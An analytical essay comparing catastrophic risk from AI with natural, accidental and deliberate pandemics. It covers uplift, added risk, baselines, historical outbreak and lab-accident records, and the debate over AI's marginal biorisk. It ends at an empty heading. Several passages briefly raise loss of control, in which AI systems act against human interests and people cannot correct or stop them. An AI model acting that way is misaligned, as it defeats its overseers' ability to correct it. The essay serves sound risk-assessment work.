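# Catastrophic risk from AI compared with natural and engineered pandemics, and what it means for priorities

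## What is being compared

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems will cause a global disaster or help people to cause one. Pandemics, epidemics that spread across much of the world, are a much older danger, and can start in nature, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. The two risks overlap because AI systems have become good at biology. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory work and help when it goes wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have also used a more specialised biological tool to generate a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Medicine stands to gain a great deal from these abilities, but they might also help someone who wants to do harm.

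People disagree about how much AI adds to the danger from engineered pathogens. Some hold that it changes little because people could engineer dangerous pathogens without it. Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University point out that even non-experts could already cause biological harm. Others hold that AI makes a known danger more likely or worse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies to the sceptics that AI could give the ability to people who until now have had only the motive. The debate was continuing in autumn 2026. Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that AI-designed viruses are a reason to build layers of defence while there is time. A month later, Kaelber (2026) wrote in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic had disclosed five cases of users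 asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins, and that this disclosure had added to the debate over whether to slow AI down.

Taken literally, the two positions do not contradict each other, because engineered pathogens can be possible without AI and also several times likelier with it. The disagreement is about how much AI raises the risk. The researcher David Manheim said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing," so anyone estimating the increase has to specify which risk is growing and from what starting point.

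### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

The narrow comparison is between the risk of epidemics that AI helps to cause and the pandemic risk that would exist without AI. It covers only biological risk, and the question is how much worse AI makes it.

The broad comparison sets every way AI could lead to catastrophe against every way a pandemic could begin. The main addition on the AI side is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. In 2023 the heads of several AI companies and many researchers signed a one-sentence statement that made this broad comparison, placing the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites it as one end of the range of expert opinion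 on loss of control. The study *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* also makes the broad comparison, ranking misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with people's intentions, above solar storms, super-volcanoes, and both natural and engineered pandemics.

The answers to the two comparisons are largely independent. Someone who believes that chatbots add almost nothing to the danger of biological attack can still rank AI above pandemics because of loss of control. It is also consistent to find loss of control implausible, as many experts do, and still want strict limits on what chatbots will explain about viruses. If a trial finds that AI fails to help novices in a laboratory, that is evidence about the narrow comparison but almost none about the broad one.

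AI's contribution to the two risks is also calculated differently. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, separate risks that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, from risks that AI creates, such as an AI system going rogue. Epidemics belong in the first group because the risk exists without AI, and AI raises or lowers it. The risk of losing control of AI would be zero if there were no AI, so all of it counts as AI's contribution, and it can't be expressed as a multiple of a baseline without AI.

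AI risk and pandemic risk also overlap, which can distort the broad comparison. An epidemic that AI helped to cause is both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic. As an invented example, total AI risk might be 3% and total pandemic risk 4%, with 1% included in both. Counting the shared 1% only as AI risk makes the two equal at 3%. Counting it only as pandemic risk makes AI risk half of pandemic risk, 2% against 4%. Neither method is wrong, but a ranking is hard to use if it doesn't state which one it follows.

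### Baseline risk, added risk and uplift

A natural pandemic begins when a pathogen passes to people without laboratory involvement or a hostile act. An accidental one begins when a pathogen escapes from people who were studying or handling it, and a deliberate one begins when somebody releases a pathogen to do harm. Forecasters usually group accidents and attacks together as human-caused epidemics and count only those above a minimum size, often 100,000 deaths. An engineered pathogen is one that people deliberately built or altered. It can escape by accident, and an attacker can use a natural pathogen, so estimates for "engineered pandemics" and bioterrorism are not interchangeable.

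Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system or capability in question. Added risk is the risk with that system or capability minus the baseline. Much of the literature calls this marginal risk, using "marginal" as economists do, to mean additional rather than small. Added risk would be negative if AI prevented more epidemics than it helped cause.

Uplift is how much more people can do with AI than a control group can do with only other sources, usually the internet. Researchers can measure it, within limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a realistic test of weapons work could break national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often use similar but harmless tasks instead.

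Several steps separate uplift from added risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from four quantities: the number of actors, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. An uplift study mainly informs the third, the likelihood of success. If hardly anyone tries, a large gain in skill raises the risk estimate only a little, and if most of the baseline risk comes from accidents in professional laboratories, helping novices does not change that part.

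In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked specialists in biosecurity and virology, and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions), to consider a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded at a set of laboratory tasks with AI, against 5% without it. Given that result, the median forecast probability of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold uplift to roughly double the risk. Their judgments about a hypothetical result can't be checked yet, but they suggest that an uplift figure shouldn't be read as a risk figure.

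### Ratio and difference

The numbers in this paragraph and the next are invented. Suppose that the chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.1% a year without AI, and that AI multiplies it by five, to 0.5%, which adds 0.4 percentage points. Suppose also that natural pandemics of the same size have a 2% chance each year. AI then raises total pandemic risk by less than a fifth, from about 2.1% to about 2.5%, and a health minister with one budget might reasonably go on worrying mostly about natural pandemics. If the natural risk were 0.1% instead, the same 0.4-point increase would triple the total, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

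In this case, AI makes such an epidemic five times as likely, but the risk rises by only 0.4 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.5%. People who are more worried about AI would probably cite the first figure, and those who are less worried the second. A relative figure can also make the same increase sound modest, because a 2% risk that rises by one fifth also goes up by 0.4 points.

Koessler and colleagues prefer the difference to the ratio, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. That seems right for decisions about money and effort, since how much a measure can save depends on how much risk there is to remove. The ratio is still useful because people who disagree widely about the baseline may agree on how much AI multiplies it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that relative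 risk allows meaningful comparisons even where the absolute probabilities are uncertain. It is sensible to give both. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for instance, the median expert's estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when experts assumed certain AI capabilities. The risk grew by a factor of five, as in the invented case, but the difference of 1.2 percentage points is three times as large.

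Even the difference leaves out severity. The usual way to include it is to calculate expected deaths, which are the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the deaths it would cause, summed over all outcomes. With invented numbers again, an added annual risk of 0.4 percentage points for an epidemic that would kill 5 million people comes to 20,000 expected deaths a year. A 2% annual risk of one that would kill 200,000 comes to 4,000, so the less likely epidemic is the bigger problem by this measure.

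### Threshold, period and counterfactual

Three choices can change the answer before anyone has looked at any evidence.

Comparisons depend partly on the threshold, which is how bad an event must be to count. According to AEI's *global existential risks*, US legislation defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, and an existential risk as the risk of human extinction. Many academic writers also call it an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but permanently loses most of its future prospects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives yearly estimates for engineered pathogens at three levels of severity, both for a baseline and for a more dangerous period ahead, which it calls the "time of perils". The estimates do not isolate AI, but they show how the threshold affects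 the figures. The table gives the domain experts' figures, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| People killed | Baseline, per year | Time of perils, per year | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 0.18% | 0.58% | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| More than 10% | 0.0216% | 0.0897% | 4.2 | 0.068 |
| Everyone | 0.0000% | 0.0228% | none (division by zero) | 0.023 |

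As the severity threshold rises, the ratio grows and the difference shrinks. The experts and superforecasters also disagree more. For the time of perils, the experts' figure is about seven times the superforecasters' at the 1% level and more than a hundred times theirs for extinction. Extinction is by far the least likely outcome in the table, but it accounts for half of the experts' expected deaths for that period, so the total depends heavily on the estimate that is hardest to check.

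The threshold may matter more than anything else in the broad comparison. A threshold of 100,000 deaths includes dangers that have already killed on that scale, as pandemics have and loss of control over AI has not. Neither has ever caused human extinction, so a comparison at that threshold rests on argument and judgment.

The period matters because risks accumulate, and not always evenly. To use invented figures again, a steady risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century, and a steady 0.5% comes to about 39%. The ratio between them falls from five to about four, while the difference grows from 0.4 percentage points to about 30. But if AI raises the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.5% for only ten years, until defences catch up, the century's total is about 13%, less than four points above the baseline. Very short periods also mislead. Koessler and colleagues observe that a twelve-month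 window would suit the business year but miss biological weapons that take several years to develop.

Yearly rates are a poor way to express the risk of losing control of AI, because many people who worry about it have in mind a single dangerous period rather than a hazard that recurs like influenza. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% for the century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05% a year, half of a 0.1% yearly epidemic risk. If it all falls within one decade, it is about 0.5% a year during that decade, five times the epidemic risk.

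The comparison also needs a counterfactual baseline, a world without AI, and AI developers do not agree on one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Williams and colleagues found that the safety policies of at least six companies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a point of comparison. They remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers.

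A post-AI baseline rises as new models add risk, so it can hide the total increase. If each of ten successive models adds a tenth to the risk left by the one before, every release looks tolerable, but the final risk is 2.6 times the original. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses a common name for this, the "boiling frog" dynamic. A post-AI baseline can show what one more release changes, but measuring how much AI as a whole has added to pandemic risk requires a comparison with a world without AI.

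A 2023 baseline would also attribute to AI some changes that were coming anyway, since biotechnology would have kept getting cheaper and better without chatbots. A cleaner test, which Koessler and colleagues borrow from law, is whether the harm would have occurred without the model. By this test, AI adds nothing to the risk if an attacker uses a chatbot at every stage but would have done as much damage without it. If an attacker asks a single question and would otherwise have given up, all of the harm counts as added by AI. Records of who asked what don't show which attackers would have done the same damage without the chatbot.

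## The historical record of pandemics, laboratory accidents and attacks

Chatbots that can discuss virology are only a few years old, so counts of past events from nearly all of recorded history can serve as a baseline for risk without AI. There have been hundreds of natural epidemics and hundreds of recorded laboratory infections, though few of those infections spread beyond the first person infected. There have been fewer than about two dozen biological attacks, and no known pandemic began with an engineered pathogen. Estimates of natural pandemic risk therefore rest on far more evidence than estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens.

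### Natural pandemics

Among the worst natural pandemics, the Black Death killed about 10% of the world's population and the 1918 influenza killed 2.5% to 5%, according to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. COVID-19 has about seven million recorded deaths, less than 0.1% of humanity, although estimates that include unrecorded deaths are much higher.

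In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled a worldwide list of epidemics since 1600 to find out how often such events happen. They measured each one's intensity as deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration. When they wrote, COVID-19 was killing about 2.5 million people a year, or 0.33 per thousand. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 per thousand a year, about seventeen times as many. They left out epidemics that were still active, and all those after 1945 because vaccines and drugs had changed how epidemics end. That left 395, of which 182 had usable figures for both deaths and duration.

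They then estimated separately how intense an epidemic is likely to be and how many begin each year. A single curve fits the intensities of very different diseases over almost four orders of magnitude. For large epidemics it is a power law with an exponent of −0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. The number of epidemics per year has varied ninefold over the centuries, so they let it change over time and used the count for 2000 to 2019 to estimate today's risk. An epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19 now comes once in 129 years on average, a chance of about 0.8% a year. One as intense as the 1918 influenza comes once in 877 years. In 1918, when new epidemics were more frequent, that figure was 181 years.

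Many people still quote a higher number from the original version by Marani and colleagues, which put the interval for a COVID-like event at 59 years, or about 1.7% a year, rounded to "2%" in later summaries. In March 2023 the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). Likelier's *What are the odds of dying in the next pandemic?* quotes the notice's explanation that the code had added together the epidemics of two successive years and treated the sum as one year's count. The Marani paper's summary box still gives the old 38% chance of living through a COVID-like pandemic, and the corrected text gives 17%, but both percentages refer to an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 turned out to be, a rough allowance for what might have happened without lockdowns and similar measures. For COVID-19's actual intensity, an interval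 of 129 years implies a chance of about 54% in a century.

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, doubt that history alone can supply the answer. If the worst events are very rare, a short record will usually miss them, and the average will come out too low. They give the example of filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola, where the fitted curve stretches further towards huge outbreaks as later outbreaks join the data. (They add that the outbreaks may also really be getting worse.)

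Their alternative comes from the insurance industry, which uses simulations to price earthquake and flood insurance. Each simulated epidemic begins with properties drawn at random from ranges based on past outbreaks. It then spreads through a model of the world's population, travel, health systems and countermeasures until transmission stops. The team, most of whom work for the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, simulated the coming year 100,000 times in this way.

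The simulations average 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, about two thirds of them from influenza, and another 26,000 from viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. In nine simulated years out of ten, however, new respiratory epidemics kill fewer than about 1,400 people. Events that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4% of simulated events but cause 68% of the deaths. The 1918 influenza is the only pandemic of the past century or so that may have been that large, so most of the 2.5 million comes from a kind of event that has happened at most once in that time.

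Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3%, but it isn't clear which COVID-19 death toll they used. They cite the 6.5 million deaths reported by the end of 2022, yet their results give a 4.2% chance of a pandemic with at least ten million deaths. A 2% to 3% chance corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths. That range would make more sense as an estimate of COVID-19's full toll, since the World Health Organization had already estimated 14.8 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

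A commercial forecast is close to theirs. Fortune (2023) reported that Airfinity, a London disease forecasting company, estimated a 27.5% chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by 2033, or about 3.2% a year if the risk is the same every year.

| Estimate | Event at least as bad as | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | COVID-19, by intensity | 0.8% |
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | 1918 influenza, by intensity | 0.11% |
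| Madhav and colleagues | COVID-19, by deaths | 2–3% |
| Madhav and colleagues | 10 million deaths | 4.2% |
| Madhav and colleagues | 100 million deaths | 0.6% |
| Airfinity, in Fortune | COVID-19, by deaths | about 3.2% |

Part of the gap arises because intensity and total deaths rank epidemics differently. A slow pandemic can kill many people at a low intensity. The rest of the gap is harder to judge because some of the simulation's data and code are proprietary. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), a critique from the University of Leeds, raises "significant concerns" about Ginkgo's modelling and argues that it inflates the predicted loss in years of life. The simulation has since appeared as a chapter in *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on health spending, where Madhav and colleagues kept the same headline figures. A chance of about 1% to 3% a year for a COVID-scale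 natural pandemic seems reasonable, but the expected deaths are much less certain than the frequency.

The simulation excludes laboratory accidents and bioterrorism, which is one reason Madhav and colleagues call their total a lower bound. Their figures can therefore represent natural risk without counting human-caused epidemics twice.

Natural risk may also be changing for reasons unrelated to AI. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerge three times as often, in line with recent trends, an event like the 1918 influenza would occur once every 292 years instead of every 877. Deforestation, livestock farming and air travel raise the risk, while vaccines, sanitation and better general health lower it. 80,000 Hours guesses that natural pandemics are becoming more frequent but much less damaging, so the overall danger is falling, but says good data are hard to find.

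### What human survival rules out

No list of past epidemics can include one that killed everybody, so the best evidence about the risk of extinction is that humanity has survived so far. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this survival to calculate that bound.

Suppose natural causes have a constant chance μ of wiping out humanity each year. The probability of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so μ is almost certainly lower. With a less strict threshold of a one in ten chance of survival, setting e^(−200,000μ) equal to 0.1 gives μ = 2.303 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year, which is roughly 0.1% a century. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago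 lowers this bound to about 1 in 870,000 a year.

A long history is evidence against high extinction rates, even though only a species that has survived can do this calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether any such species would see a long history however dangerous its past, using several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If extinction rates had been very high, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so quickly, and would look back on a short past. In their simplest model, correcting for this effect changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The argument fails only if developing science takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, with almost no chance of it happening early. They find that implausible, since chance plays some part in almost every biological and cultural process.

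The bound covers asteroids, volcanoes, disease and unknown natural dangers combined, so the share from pandemics must be smaller. It applies only to extinction, so it does not rule out a repeat of the Black Death.

The calculation also gives no reassurance about engineered pathogens. It works because earlier generations faced dangers at least as great as today's, but nobody 100,000 years ago lived with laboratories that could alter a virus. Natural diseases are a poor guide to engineered ones because, as 80,000 Hours points out, evolution doesn't select viruses for being as deadly as possible, whereas a person who wanted to cause harm might. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also mention a borderline case, a natural disease that modern technology spreads further than it could once have gone.

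### Laboratory accidents

Counts of laboratory infections depend heavily on how hard people look for them. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found 309 infected people in published reports, eight of whom died. A later review by an overlapping team, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues), covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 cases. Three more years are unlikely to have more than doubled the count, so much of the increase probably came from a different search.

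Many laboratory accidents never appear in journals. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report them. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 accidents and deliberate releases, drawn from news stories, official files, books and academic papers. An earlier review that relied on the medical literature had found three of them. Manheim and Lewis consider their own list an underestimate because workers' fear of blame and laboratories' fear of losing funding discourage reporting.

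Most reported accidents ended with nobody ill or with one sick worker. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 release reports to the US Centers for Disease Control between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infection, and none of these led to a death or a second case. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents, six of which involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, common causes of food poisoning. Errors of procedure caused 69.3% of the incidents that one review found for 2000 to 2021, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*.

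A few laboratory accidents have spread disease beyond the laboratory. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed one person, a year after the disease had disappeared in nature. In 2004 two researchers in Beijing caught SARS, the respiratory disease that had spread to several countries the year before. Between six and eleven other people then caught it, depending on the source, and the mother of one of the researchers died. Manheim and Lewis also list a near miss from 2004 and 2005, in which nobody was infected. Several thousand laboratories around the world received samples of H2N2 influenza, the type that caused the 1957 pandemic, as part of a diagnostic test.

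The 1977 influenza epidemic is probably the accident that matters most for pandemic risk. An H1N1 strain appeared that year, infected millions of people worldwide and made young people ill more often than old people. Influenza viruses change constantly as they circulate, but this one closely matched a strain from 1950, as though it had been kept frozen since then. 80,000 Hours describes the evidence as consistent with a faulty vaccine trial. Manheim and Lewis class the event as an accident but list the type of programme behind it as "unclear". If they are right that it was an accident, people handling a pathogen have already started a global epidemic without genetic engineering or any intent to cause harm.

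A laboratory accident may also have started the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin is still unresolved. The answer would make little difference to Marani and colleagues' natural baseline, because they excluded COVID-19 from the data they fitted and used it only for comparison. But if it was an accident, it would greatly increase the recorded death toll from laboratory accidents. Seven million recorded deaths, spread over the half century since 1975, come to 140,000 a year, far more than all the other accidents in these lists combined, unless the 1977 influenza killed on a similar scale.

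### Attacks and state programmes

Deliberate attacks have killed far fewer people than natural disease has. The best known is the 2001 mailing of anthrax letters to American news organisations and two senators, which infected 22 people and killed five. Manheim and Lewis note that the attack depended on access to a research laboratory and professional experience. In 1984, followers of the Rajneesh religious movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon to influence an election, making more than 750 people ill.

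Other groups were more ambitious but achieved less. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, laboratories and members with scientific degrees. The cult attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, according to a reconstruction led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, which Sørensen draws on in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*. All of them failed. At its peak, Islamic State spent more than $10 million a year on chemical and biological weapons and had hundreds of people working on them. It carried out dozens of chemical attacks but never had a usable biological weapon.

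States have done more harm. During the Second World War, Japan's Unit 731 killed thousands of people in China through biological warfare and human experiments. In the late 1970s, an anthrax outbreak in Rhodesia caused thousands of infections and at least 82 deaths. Manheim and Lewis class it as an intentional release.

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In its best-known disaster, anthrax accidentally escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and drifted over the city. 80,000 Hours puts the deaths at about 60, while Manheim and Lewis put them at more than 100. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans even the development of such weapons, had been in force for four years. The Soviet authorities covered up the cause, and no Russian leader acknowledged it until Boris Yeltsin's presidency. A count of weapons programmes based on official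 statements would therefore have missed the largest one for years.

Most of these attacks could not have become pandemics even if they had gone as planned. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, and five of Aum Shinrikyo's six attempts involved a toxin, which can't spread at all. Using this history to judge the risk of a deliberate pandemic therefore means extrapolating to a different kind of event.

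### Few attackers, or few who are able?

Manheim told Transformer that anyone thinking about terrorism should start by asking why it is so rare. For biological attacks, the obvious possible explanations are that hardly anyone wants to carry one out, or that people want to but can't.

Attacks are extremely rare even though many people have relevant training, which suggests a shortage of motive. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Sørensen reports an estimate from Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in virology that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses. If even one in a thousand of them wanted to start an epidemic, there would be about thirty trained attackers. Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State had the motive, the money and the staff, but both ended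 up using chemicals, which suggests a shortage of ability.

Many biologists have the ability to carry out an attack but no motive, and the two groups wanted to attack but weren't capable enough. An attack requires ability and motive, and very few people seem to have had both. A handful of cases can't establish much more than that.

How much AI could increase the number of attacks depends on how many people want to carry one out and what share of them can. Suppose there is one successful attack per decade. It could be that ten people per decade want to carry one out and one in ten of them can, or that 1,000 want to and one in a thousand can. If AI doubled the share who can, there would be two attacks per decade in either case. If AI enabled half of them to carry one out, there would be five attacks per decade in the first case and 500 in the second. The historical record and the effect of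 a small improvement in ability would be the same in both cases, so we would find out which one we are in only after a large improvement, when it would be too late to plan for it.

To tell the two apart in advance, researchers would need to know how many people have tried and failed, or thought about it and given up, but such people rarely leave records. Steph Batalis of CSET contrasted this in Transformer with cyberattacks, which provide a huge sample of both successes and failures. According to Sørensen's summary, the Danish centre's 2026 threat assessment concludes that the risk depends increasingly on intention and less on technology and access. If so, ability is already becoming less of a barrier, with or without chatbots, and a baseline from the 1990s would be too low.

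### How much an empty record can prove

The formula that gives a tight bound on natural extinction gives a very loose one for engineered pandemics, because the record is so much shorter. Genetic engineering dates from the 1970s, so the record covers about 50 years without a known engineered pandemic. Setting e^(−50μ) equal to 0.05 gives μ = 3.0 ÷ 50, or 6% a year. At that rate, there would be a one in twenty chance of seeing no engineered pandemic in 50 years. This upper bound adds little, because it was already reasonable to believe that the yearly risk was below 6% without the data.

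More plausible rates are almost impossible to tell apart. The experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% at the baseline and 1.5% with certain AI capabilities. Fifty years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 86% at the lower rate and 47% at the higher one, which would favour the lower rate by less than two to one. It would take about 250 years without one to favour the lower rate by twenty to one. A fivefold increase in risk could therefore go unnoticed for decades if people relied on the occurrence of epidemics to detect it.

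The historical record may include at least one human-caused epidemic, counting accidents. If the 1977 influenza came from an accident and killed at least 100,000 people, there has been one such epidemic in about 50 years, or 2% a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 11%, which includes the experts' estimate of 0.3%. If COVID-19 also came from a laboratory, which may never be known, the count is two and the simple estimate doubles to 4% a year.

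All of this also assumes a constant rate, but the rate has probably changed. The number of high-security laboratories has grown, biotechnology has become cheaper, and the largest known state programme has ended. An average over 50 years combines periods before and after these changes, so it may not describe any of them well, especially the present.

The uncertainty is greatest for the events that would matter most. A 1% yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 100 million people would mean one million expected deaths a year, two fifths of the 2.5 million that Madhav and colleagues estimate for natural respiratory pandemics. A 0.01% yearly chance would mean only 10,000 expected deaths a year. The past 50 years without such a pandemic are consistent with either probability, since even at 1% a year the chance of getting through 50 years without one is about 61%. If AI doubled the risk,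 it would add a million expected deaths a year at the higher probability and 10,000 at the lower.

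## Whether existing dangers make AI's contribution marginal

Past epidemics can't show whether AI is already raising the risk, so much of the debate has relied on reasoning about what an attacker needs and how much of it a chatbot could supply. The best-known sceptical argument starts from the danger that existed before chatbots, and goes roughly like this:

1. People can already cause serious biological harm without AI.
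2. The information they would need is public.
3. The hard parts are physical, and a chatbot can't do them.
4. AI therefore adds little to the risk.
5. Attention to AI draws effort away from older gaps in biosecurity.

Most of this list comes from *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer Batalis wrote for CSET, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review by thirteen researchers, some of them at the AI companies Cohere and Mistral. Both are more careful than the list suggests.

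### The case for a small contribution

Batalis supports the claim about public information by noting that many people already learn the relevant biology. Advanced high-school courses in the United States include simple genetic engineering, and more than 75,000 people have taken part in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Free videos and online courses explain much of the same material. Experts can also use the scientific literature, which is detailed so that other scientists can repeat the work. A chatbot could save a novice from having to find sources, choose between them and learn the vocabulary, but she found it unclear whether, or by how much, this would improve on an internet search.

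Reading about laboratory work also doesn't make someone able to do it. Peppin and colleagues describe an attack as a chain of stages in which gathering information comes early and harm occurs only after someone has physically produced and released an agent. An attacker needs equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn through practice and can't easily write down. The review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. It also quotes OpenAI's 2024 assessment that its o1 models could help experts with planning but could not replace the hands-on skills that non-experts lack.

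Biological design tools, which predict or design proteins and other molecules, raise a different concern because they might help someone create a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. Peppin and colleagues again thought the need for expertise limited the risk mainly to states and sophisticated groups. They also expected these tools to improve slowly and unevenly, since biological data are expensive to produce and often proprietary.

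The few trials comparing chatbots with the internet had found no clear gain. The review concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but added that dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, but that evidence reveals little about the models of late 2026. Batalis likewise limited her analysis to the tools of autumn 2023. By April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, described its models as not yet able to pose severe biological risks but "on the cusp" of doing so.

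The claim about attention could be true even if AI added a great deal of risk. CSET warns that focusing solely on AI may distract from basic weaknesses in biosecurity, such as US policies on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, which don't clearly define the research they cover. Another old gap is in synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check what customers order and who they are. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, US rules still don't require all private suppliers to do this.

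It is less clear that concern about AI has made such gaps worse. Batalis herself gives a counterexample, an executive order on AI that required synthesis screening for federally funded research. Many defences also work regardless of where a threat comes from, and *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) recommends this approach. Spending on chatbot testing does little about laboratory accidents, but spending on synthesis screening may help against attackers whether or not they use a chatbot. Whether concern about AI takes effort from older problems therefore depends on which measures the people worried about AI ask for.

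### A way to measure added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out what someone would have to show before claiming that a model adds risk. They were writing about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. A developer can't withdraw such a model or monitor its use, so many people expected open models to be especially dangerous. The procedure has six steps and works for closed models too:

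1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources. "AI and bioweapons" is too broad. A novice working alone and a state laboratory need separate analyses.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning the harm to expect without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal. In biology these include synthesis screening and public health systems.
4. Look for evidence of added risk, given those defences. A model that only repeats what is on Wikipedia duplicates a risk that was already there. A model that overwhelms a defence adds to it.
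5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, since defenders will react and may use AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

The procedure supports the sceptics in only one of Kapoor and colleagues' two worked examples. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because tools for this had existed for years and defenders could use them as well. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the added risk considerable. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but open models let non-experts produce them in large numbers, and there was no good defence.

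Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. The biosecurity study identified a threat and included some discussion of defences, but did not estimate the existing risk or give evidence of added risk. The researchers stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open models have made society less safe. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

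Failure to show that AI adds much risk is strong evidence that it adds little only if researchers have looked hard, and in 2024 they had not looked very hard. Much of the remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden on those who think AI is dangerous. By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, reports that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

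Requiring proof of harm and taking precautions without it both make sense for some purposes. A scientist deciding what to believe should probably wait for evidence, but a company deciding whether to add safeguards has to weigh the harm from an unnecessary safeguard against the harm from lacking a needed one. If a mistake could contribute to a pandemic, requiring proof first seems hard to defend. However, precautionary restrictions may also block useful work in medicine.

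Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle such decisions. It has no way to weigh benefits against added risk, and it covers only known kinds of danger. It also leaves out scenarios in which AI systems take over, so its results don't apply to loss of control.

### Multiplying a danger that already exists

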